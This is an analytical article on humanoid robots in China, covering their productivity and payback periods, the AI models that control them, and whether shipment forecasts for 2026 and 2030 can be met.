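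During the livestream in June, Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics department, said the main remaining problem was matching the pace of human workers while staying very reliable. At the time, AgiBot's robots were performing about as well as those in any published humanoid trial. UBTECH has since released the Walker S3, which has more computing power and a longer operating time, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026), but neither change by itself shows that the robot works faster.

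AgiBot has made more optimistic claims. Qiao (2025), in *AgiBot Robot Starts at Fulin Precision Plant*, reported that four of its wheeled A2-W robots had sorted more than 800 boxes in three hours and that each might replace up to two workers. Each robot sorted about 67 boxes an hour. A person can probably move light boxes faster than that, so a robot would most likely have to work longer hours to replace two workers.

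Longer hours can make up for some lack of speed, as the table shows.

| Robot's productivity compared with a person's | Hours of work needed to match an eight-hour shift (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 20%, the Liuzhou employee's estimate | 40 |
| 30%, the bottom of UBTECH's range | 27 |
| 50%, the top of UBTECH's range | 16 |
| 80%, UBTECH's target for 2027 | 10 |

At 30% of a worker's hourly output, a robot can't do as much as one worker does in a shift, even if it runs 24 hours a day. At 50% it can, but only in a factory that operates for at least 16 hours a day. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told the Financial Times that 80% might be enough because robots don't take breaks or holidays. The calculation supports this if repairs don't use up the extra hours.

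### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

The simplest payback calculation divides a robot's price by the labour cost it saves each year. MERICS puts the average price of an industrial humanoid in China at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan and cites an annual labour cost of 80,000 yuan from the brokerage Guotai Securities.

Suppose a factory pays 400,000 yuan for a robot that is half as productive as a person. The robot works 11 hours a day, as the robots at Longcheer did, and replaces half the work of one person on the same shift. If that worker costs 80,000 yuan a year, the robot saves 40,000 yuan a year and takes ten years to cover its price.

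The result changes as follows if one input varies and the others stay the same.

| Input | Range | Payback period (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 300,000 to 500,000 yuan | 7.5 to 12.5 years |
| Shifts per day | two to one | 5 to 10 years |
| Productivity compared with a person's | 80% to 20% | 6.25 to 25 years |

Productivity matters most because it is the least certain input. Halving the robot's price or doubling its productivity would cut the payback period to five years, but published estimates of productivity differ by a factor of four, while prices differ by less than a factor of two.

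Running costs lengthen the payback period more when productivity is low. If repairs, electricity and technical support cost 20,000 yuan a year, the payback period doubles from 10 to 20 years at 50% productivity, and rises from 6.25 to about nine years at 80%. The 20,000 yuan is an assumption, since makers do not publish these costs for robots in regular use.

Guotai Securities considers a humanoid commercially viable at 160,000 yuan, the cost of two years of labour at 80,000 yuan a year. That threshold assumes the robot fully replaces one worker. If it did only half a worker's work, its price would have to fall to 80,000 yuan for the same two-year payback.

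Even with favourable inputs, a robot would take about 2.3 years to pay for itself, before running costs. This assumes that it costs 300,000 yuan, reaches 80% productivity and works two shifts, which would save 128,000 yuan a year. UBTECH's average revenue per full-size humanoid was about 641,000 yuan in the first half of 2026, including some revenue from services. At that price, a robot with 50% productivity working one shift would take 16 years to pay for itself.

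State media reported far higher savings for State Grid's robots. Each was said to save $74,000 to $119,000 a year, the annual cost of six to ten workers at 80,000 yuan each. Specialists who inspect high-voltage equipment cost more than factory workers, and keeping them out of danger is also valuable. But to save that much, each robot would probably still have to do the work of several people, which no factory trial has shown.

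Tam said manufacturers were ordering robots partly because they feared falling behind competitors. Such orders can raise shipments well before the robots save their owners any money.

### How AI models control the work

A vision-language-action model calculates the next small movements of the robot's arms and grippers from the latest camera images and an instruction, such as putting a tablet into a testing machine. The joint controllers carry out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

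A conventional program moves an arm through positions an engineer has set in advance. It may miss a tablet a few centimetres out of place unless the engineer has added a vision system. A vision-language-action model can adjust its movements to what the cameras show if its training included similar situations.

Google DeepMind introduced this type of model with RT-2, and Figure AI uses one called Helix in its humanoids. Galbot has separate models for grasping objects, navigating and working in shops. MERICS sees this split as a sign of how hard it is to build one model that can do everything.

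#### Where the models fail

A model that has learned a task at one workstation may fail at another. Researchers and executives told Reuters that a change in the object, lighting, viewing angle or timing could be enough to cause a failure. The problem gets worse as the robot's hand approaches its target. Jia Baoxiong, a scientist at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, described the difficulty as moving from the last ten centimetres to the last centimetre, and even the last millimetre.

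Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time at each step and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a ten-step job about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99.99% per step, it completes the job 99.9% of the time. A success rate that is useful for picking one box of medicine from a shelf can therefore be far too low for cleaning a kitchen.

The pharmacy and factory results from 2026 show different kinds of failure. Galbot's robots mostly fail at grasping, which is a weakness in controlling movement. The problems Zhang describes at Longcheer involved sensors and communication with other machines, including a lost connection to a testing machine that a better AI model would not have restored.

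The result at Longcheer also can't show how well a model handles new situations, because the robots repeated one process with similar tablets and the same equipment. AgiBot prepared them with simulations and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and engineers then spent months fixing faults on site. Li told Zhang that engineers still had to train the robots for every new use, because the robots couldn't learn a task from seeing it once.

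Videos are even weaker evidence. MERICS warns that robots in promotional videos seldom act on their own and usually follow a program or a remote operator. Tang Wenbin, head of the robotics company Yuanli Lingji, said at an industry panel in March that "a lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working."

Developers are trying to make training more varied. X Square Robot, a Chinese start-up, has collected data in 100 households, where rooms differ in lighting, clutter and objects. Others are adding world models, which predict how a scene will change after a movement. A robot could use this prediction to avoid a grip that would tip over a cup. Counterpoint expects the combination to work better in changing surroundings and to need fewer examples, but gives no test results.

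### Humanoids compared with other robots

The two deployments with published success rates, AgiBot's at Longcheer and Galbot's in pharmacies, use robots on wheels. Wheels suit flat floors, and a wheeled robot doesn't have to keep its balance while it handles an object. Legs are more useful where there are stairs or other obstacles. The analyst Poe Zhao sees potential for humanoids in homes and care facilities for this reason, but expects near-term demand to stay in dangerous, repetitive and structured work.

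Conventional robotic arms are usually more reliable than humanoids and spend more time in operation, according to Rachel Tan, secretary-general of the Shenzhen Robotics Association. Some plants are already so automated that little work is left for humanoids. At Xiaomi's car factory in Beijing, the assembly process is 91% automated, and the body workshop alone uses more than 700 industrial robots. Xiaomi is still training humanoids there for tasks such as installing nuts.

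Robot arms and humanoids are also competing to insert parts into computer equipment. At an industry fair in Shanghai in autumn 2026, AgiBot demonstrated a G2 inserting optical modules of the kind used in data centres. Flexiv Robotics demonstrated an arm that plugs memory cards into servers, and a factory in the city already uses its system, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. Both tasks require precise placement but not a human shape.

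The main argument for humanoids is that they can switch jobs. AgiBot says the G2 needs no custom tooling at Longcheer and can handle different tablet models on the same line. A factory that changes products every few months could save enough on new equipment to make up for a robot's slower speed, but a factory where the job stays the same for years would be paying for flexibility it doesn't use.

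Current robots are less flexible than this argument suggests. In January, Tam said a person had to change the Walker's hand for different tasks. AgiBot's estimate of one to two weeks to set up a new workstation applies to copying a job the robots already do. The move from inspection to speaker assembly at Longcheer is a better test of flexibility, but AgiBot would need to publish how long the change took and how the robots performed afterwards.

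Industrial robots also far outnumber humanoids. MERICS compares China's production of 12,800 humanoids in 2025 with 556,000 industrial robots, a ratio of one to 43. The industrial figure comes from an article published in August 2025, so it must cover an earlier period, probably 2024.

Humanoid production has grown since then. At the rate IDC counted for the first half of 2026, Chinese firms would ship about 47,500 humanoids a year, or one for every 12 industrial robots. But most humanoids go to laboratories, stages and training centres. Frost & Sullivan counted 1,200 robots for production work, which is equivalent to 2,400 a year, or about one for every 230 industrial robots.

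Shanghai plans to have 8,000 humanoids on factory production lines by 2028. That would be more than six times the number Frost & Sullivan counted worldwide in the first half of 2026, but only about 1.4% of MERICS's annual figure for industrial robots.

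## What the forecasts for 2026 and 2030 require

To reach IDC's forecast of over 750,000 humanoids in 2030, makers would have to ship more than 40 times as many robots as in 2025. The forecasts for 2026 require much less growth, and by the end of September makers had shipped about three-quarters of the number in one of them.

TechRepublic reports Smart Analytics Global's forecasts. Morgan Stanley's forecasts cover only China, and Global Times reports that they exclude prototypes, trials before an order and robots for a maker's own use. Omdia's longer-range forecast dates from January, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026).

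| Forecaster | Published in 2026 | Year forecast | Robots | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | August | 2026 | over 50,000 | world |
| Smart Analytics Global | August | 2026 | about 60,000 | world |
| Morgan Stanley | June | 2026 | 50,000 | China, outside customers only |
| IDC | April | 2030 | over 510,000 | world |
| IDC | September | 2030 | over 750,000 | world |
| Smart Analytics Global | August | 2030 | 500,000 | world |
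| Morgan Stanley | June | 2030 | 446,000 | China, outside customers only |
| Omdia | January | 2035 | 2.6 million | world |

### Is 2026 on course?

To meet Counterpoint's forecast for 2026, manufacturers would have to ship about 28,000 robots in the second half of the year, 27% more than Counterpoint counted in the first. To meet Smart Analytics Global's forecast, they would have to ship about 41,000, more than double that firm's first-half count.

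Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report of 4 December. Makers therefore needed only 12,000 more in the fourth quarter to reach 50,000 for the year, 25% fewer than they shipped in the third. If they matched the third quarter, the year's total would be about 54,000.

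Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 60,000 looks harder to reach. If the firm also counted 16,000 robots in the third quarter, reaching 60,000 would take about 25,000 in the fourth, over 50% more than in the third.

In Morgan Stanley's forecast of 50,000, "China's shipments" could mean robots made by Chinese firms or robots delivered to buyers in China. If Chinese firms made 95% of the robots in Counterpoint's nine-month count, they had shipped about 36,000 by the end of September and needed to ship another 14,000 in the last three months. If buyers in China received 77.9% of the robots in that count, which is IDC's figure for their share, makers had delivered about 30,000 there and needed to deliver another 20,000.

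#### Where the third-quarter growth came from

More than half of the increase came from UBTECH. The table compares each maker's third-quarter shipments, calculated from Counterpoint's market share figures, with its quarterly average for the first half.

| Maker | Average quarter, January to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 4,850 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | 3,500 | about 4,200 |
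| UBTECH | about 480 | about 3,200 |
| All others | about 2,200 | about 4,000 |
| Total | 11,000 | 16,000 |

Counterpoint attributes UBTECH's rise partly to a new series of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions. UBTECH may not keep up that pace. According to Mint's *Chinas humanoid robot investment set to accelerate*, it aims to deliver about 4,000 industrial and commercial humanoids in 2026, plus 1,500 to 2,000 household ones. Based on Counterpoint's figures, UBTECH had probably shipped about 4,100 by the end of September, so those targets leave fewer than 2,000 for the fourth quarter. Counterpoint reports a higher target of 5,000 for the Walker S series alone, but even that would leave fewer robots for the fourth quarter than UBTECH shipped in the third.

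The household target also means that most of the 13,361 reported orders for UBTECH's U1 would have to wait until 2027 or later.

Output at AgiBot, the biggest maker, has levelled off. The company had built 20,000 robots in total by September, Global Times reports, including about 5,000 since late June. It built about the same number in each of the two previous quarters. AgiBot may be holding output steady to match its orders or preparing a larger production line, but it was not growing at the rate the 2030 forecasts require.

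### How compound growth reaches 750,000

IDC's forecast for 2030 is about 41.7 times its 2025 count of 18,000. To reach it, shipments must grow at a compound rate of about 111% a year for five years, which means multiplying by about 2.11 (the fifth root of 41.7) each year.

The more humanoid robots are shipped in 2026, the more slowly shipments need to grow afterwards to meet the 2030 forecast. If 55,000 are shipped in 2026, a figure between the two world forecasts for that year, shipments would then have to grow by about 92% a year.

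| Forecast | Starting point | Growth needed each year (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, 750,000 in 2030 | 18,000 in 2025 | 111% |
| IDC, 750,000 in 2030 | 55,000 in 2026 | 92% |
| Smart Analytics Global, 500,000 in 2030 | 60,000 in 2026 | 70% |
| Morgan Stanley, 446,000 in China in 2030 | 50,000 in 2026 | 73% |
| Omdia, 2.6 million in 2035 | 13,000 in 2025 | 70% |

Omdia's rate is a ten-year average, and its forecast probably has faster growth in the early years. Fortune reports that Omdia thinks annual shipments of advanced robots could pass 1 million by the early 2030s. At a steady 70% a year, shipments would not pass 1 million until 2034.

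At 92% a year, the path to IDC's 2030 figure would look like this:

| Year | Robots shipped | Robots shipped after a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| 2027 | 106,000 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 203,000 | 106,000 |
| 2029 | 390,000 | 203,000 |
| 2030 | 750,000 | 390,000 |

Growth in the final year accounts for nearly half of the 2030 total. If shipments were flat in 2027 and then grew 92% a year, makers would ship 390,000 robots in 2030, just over half of IDC's forecast. To still reach the forecast, they would need to increase shipments by about 139% a year from 2028 to 2030. A forecast can therefore be roughly right about the market's direction but miss 2030 shipments by nearly half.

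At the average price in the first half of 2026, buyers would also have to spend about $22 billion on 750,000 robots, some 15 times the annual rate of spending in that half. Cheaper household models would reduce the total. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market to grow from $2 billion in 2026 to $15 billion in 2030. This implies that the average price will fall by only about 16%, from $40,000 to $33,600, so the forecast evidently doesn't rely on large sales of cheap companion robots.

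### Why IDC raised its forecast

IDC says it raised its 2030 forecast by about 50% because makers are adding capacity, robots are being used in more ways, and the consumer market is opening up, according to ITHome.

The stronger start to 2026 is enough to explain the increase in the 2030 forecast without them. In April, IDC expected shipments to grow by nearly 95% a year from 2025. At a constant 95%, makers would ship about 35,000 robots in all of 2026, but they shipped 25,000 in the first half alone. If they ship 55,000 in 2026 and shipments then grow at the April rate, they will ship about 800,000 in 2030. IDC could therefore have raised its 2030 forecast to 750,000 while expecting slightly slower growth after 2026 than it did in April. IDC has not published its year-by-year figures, so this is only a reconstruction.

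Manufacturing capacity shows that makers could build more robots, but not that anyone will buy them. TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) reports that Unitree has committed to expanding its capacity to 75,000 humanoids a year. Ten companies with that capacity could make all the robots in IDC's forecast. But UBTECH and Leju already have plants that can make far more than they sell.

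IDC's case for wider uses relies partly on customers' stated plans. In its research, more than 80% of users planned to use robots within three years for tasks such as stacking pallets, picking items and loading machines. These plans are evidence of interest, but a company can carry one out by buying a single robot for a trial.

IDC also predicted in April that shipments to manufacturers would more than triple in 2026. Frost & Sullivan's narrower count of robots in production work is consistent with that so far. It was 1,200 for the first half, and another 900 in the second would triple the 2025 number, though the total would be only about 2,100 robots.

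The household argument is new since April, when IDC expected wheeled humanoids and full-size two-legged ones to grow fastest, at about 120% and more than 95% a year, respectively. Small companion robots can reach large volumes without meeting a factory's standards for speed and reliability. They may be the easiest route to 750,000 shipments, but shipping them would provide little evidence of whether humanoids can do physical work.

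### How accurate earlier forecasts were

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated shipments. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2024) forecast shipments of 1,000 humanoids in 2025. Makers shipped 13,000 by Omdia's count and 18,000 by IDC's.

Omdia (2024) also underestimated shipments. It expected them to pass 10,000 a year by 2027 and reach 38,000 in 2030. They passed 10,000 in 2025, by Omdia's own count, and 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, by Counterpoint's.

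| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ABI Research, October 2024 | 1,000 robots in 2025 | 13 to 18 times as many |
| Omdia, July 2024 | over 10,000 a year by 2027 | passed two years early |
| Omdia, July 2024 | 38,000 in 2030 | passed four years early |
| Morgan Stanley, January 2026 | 14,000 in China in 2026 | over 19,000 delivered there by June |
| Morgan Stanley, second forecast | 28,000 in China in 2026 | about 30,000 delivered there by September (calculated) |
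| TrendForce, April 2026 | Chinese output up by as much as 94% in 2026 | too low, by Counterpoint's count |

Morgan Stanley's January forecast for 2026 in effect predicted no growth, since Chinese producers had shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, according to a Xinhua figure in Global Times. If China's 2026 total comes to 50,000, the January forecast will have been 72% too low and the bank's second forecast 44% too low.

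Morgan Stanley's forecast was still 28,000 in early June, Fortune reports, and the bank raised it to 50,000 on 23 June. *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026) links the change to faster mass production at companies including Xpeng and Unitree. Sheng Zhong, an analyst at the bank, also cited government support and evidence from commercial trials.

TrendForce's forecast of 94% growth would have taken Chinese output from 14,400 to about 28,000, but the five largest makers in Counterpoint's count, all Chinese, had already shipped at least 32,000 by September. TrendForce also expected Unitree and AgiBot to account for nearly 80% of shipments, but their combined share of Counterpoint's world count was about 67% for the first nine months and only 55% in the third quarter.

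Earlier forecasts were too low, which is a reason to take high forecasts seriously, but not to assume that the latest ones are also too low. A handful of makers or one cheap model can multiply sales in a market of a few thousand robots, but to go from 390,000 to 750,000, makers would have to find buyers for another 360,000 robots in a single year. Forecasters have also raised their numbers after seeing strong sales, so the old errors may not carry over.

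In January, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast more than 100,000 cumulative installations by 2027. With 16,000 in 2025 and perhaps 54,000 in 2026, the total could pass 100,000 by the middle of 2027. Predictions about what the robots would be used for look less reliable.

But Counterpoint also expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of installations in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and warehousing took 18%, or about 4,000 robots. Even if 2027 shipments stayed at the third-quarter rate of 64,000 a year, 72% would be about 46,000 robots. Counterpoint underestimated total shipments, but its forecast for industrial use now looks much too high.

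### The case against 750,000

In April, Smart Analytics Global warned in *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* that demand for exploration and validation, which drove early sales, was nearing its limit. The firm said growth so far had been largely supply-driven and expected more companies to merge or fail from 2027, especially those that had expanded before demand was proven. It still forecasts 500,000 humanoids in 2030, but expects businesses to buy them for regular work rather than for exploration and validation.

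Older orders may also have raised shipments in the first half of 2026. Tarre reports 35,000 orders, and roughly 21,000 robots shipped in 2024 and 2025. That left at least 14,000 to deliver, equal to more than half of the shipments in the first half of 2026. Some of those orders may run over several years or fall through, but the rise in shipments still doesn't prove that new orders rose as fast.

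In IDC's breakdown, research, performances and data collection accounted for about 17,250 robots in the first half of 2026, or 34,500 at an annual rate. If those uses accounted for no more in 2030, other customers would have to buy about 715,000 robots that year to meet the forecast, 46 times their current annual rate.

Factories are unlikely to fill that gap quickly. Counterpoint says manufacturing and warehouse projects are still at the proof-of-concept stage and expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. Mint reports that Morgan Stanley expects only small-scale commercial use in selected tasks that year. The bank also notes that development spending can drive hardware orders before widespread adoption, so shipments could keep rising for a while even if few robots did productive work.

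AI models for robots are improving, but from a low level. Morgan Stanley cites a robotics benchmark on which a newer model succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6%. A robot that fails more than half the time isn't ready for a production line, although benchmarks usually test more varied tasks than AgiBot's robots faced at Longcheer.

IDC is also cautious about robot hands. It says industrial use of dexterous hands is still exploratory and expects testing of their uses to continue for the next three years, according to IT之家's November report *IDC：2026 年全球灵巧手出货量约 2.5 万台，中国厂商占比超 85%*. Ordinary grippers remain cheaper and easier to maintain for repetitive work with fixed shapes. Humanoids can use grippers, so IDC's forecast could still hold if hands progress slowly, but slow progress weakens the argument that a humanoid can soon take over any job a person does by hand.

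Large automation plans can also be mistaken for humanoid demand. Toyota estimates that it may need around 400,000 robots from 2028, equal to more than half of IDC's 2030 forecast. But most would be conventional industrial machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), and Toyota has not approved a budget.

### Results that would favour each side

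The first half of 2027 will be an early test. At 92% growth, IDC would count about 48,000 robots in those six months. A count near 32,000 would mean quarterly shipments had hardly grown since the third quarter of 2026, when Counterpoint counted 16,000.

The mix of buyers matters as much as the total. If shipments for research, performances and data collection stayed at 17,250, a total of 48,000 would require nearly 31,000 for all other uses, four times as many as a year earlier. Growth on that scale in factories and warehouses would be strong evidence for IDC's view. If most of the growth came from companion robots, shipments could still reach IDC's forecast, but the doubts about industrial work would remain.

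Demand for service robots is harder to interpret. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues, and it expects AgiBot to have about 1,000 at Chimelong's theme parks by the end of 2026. A photograph in Global Times shows one of them giving a tea ceremony demonstration. A park may value such demonstrations as an attraction for years, or it may stop buying robots once the novelty fades, and one large order isn't enough to tell which will happen.

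Morgan Stanley names repeat purchases, productive working hours and efficiency compared with people as the signs to watch. If Longcheer orders many more G2 robots after its first batch and other factories reorder after a year of use, slow industrial adoption will be a much weaker objection to the forecasts. If factories keep announcing trials but reorder few robots, while data-collection centres and universities cut their purchases, the 2030 forecasts will probably have to come down.
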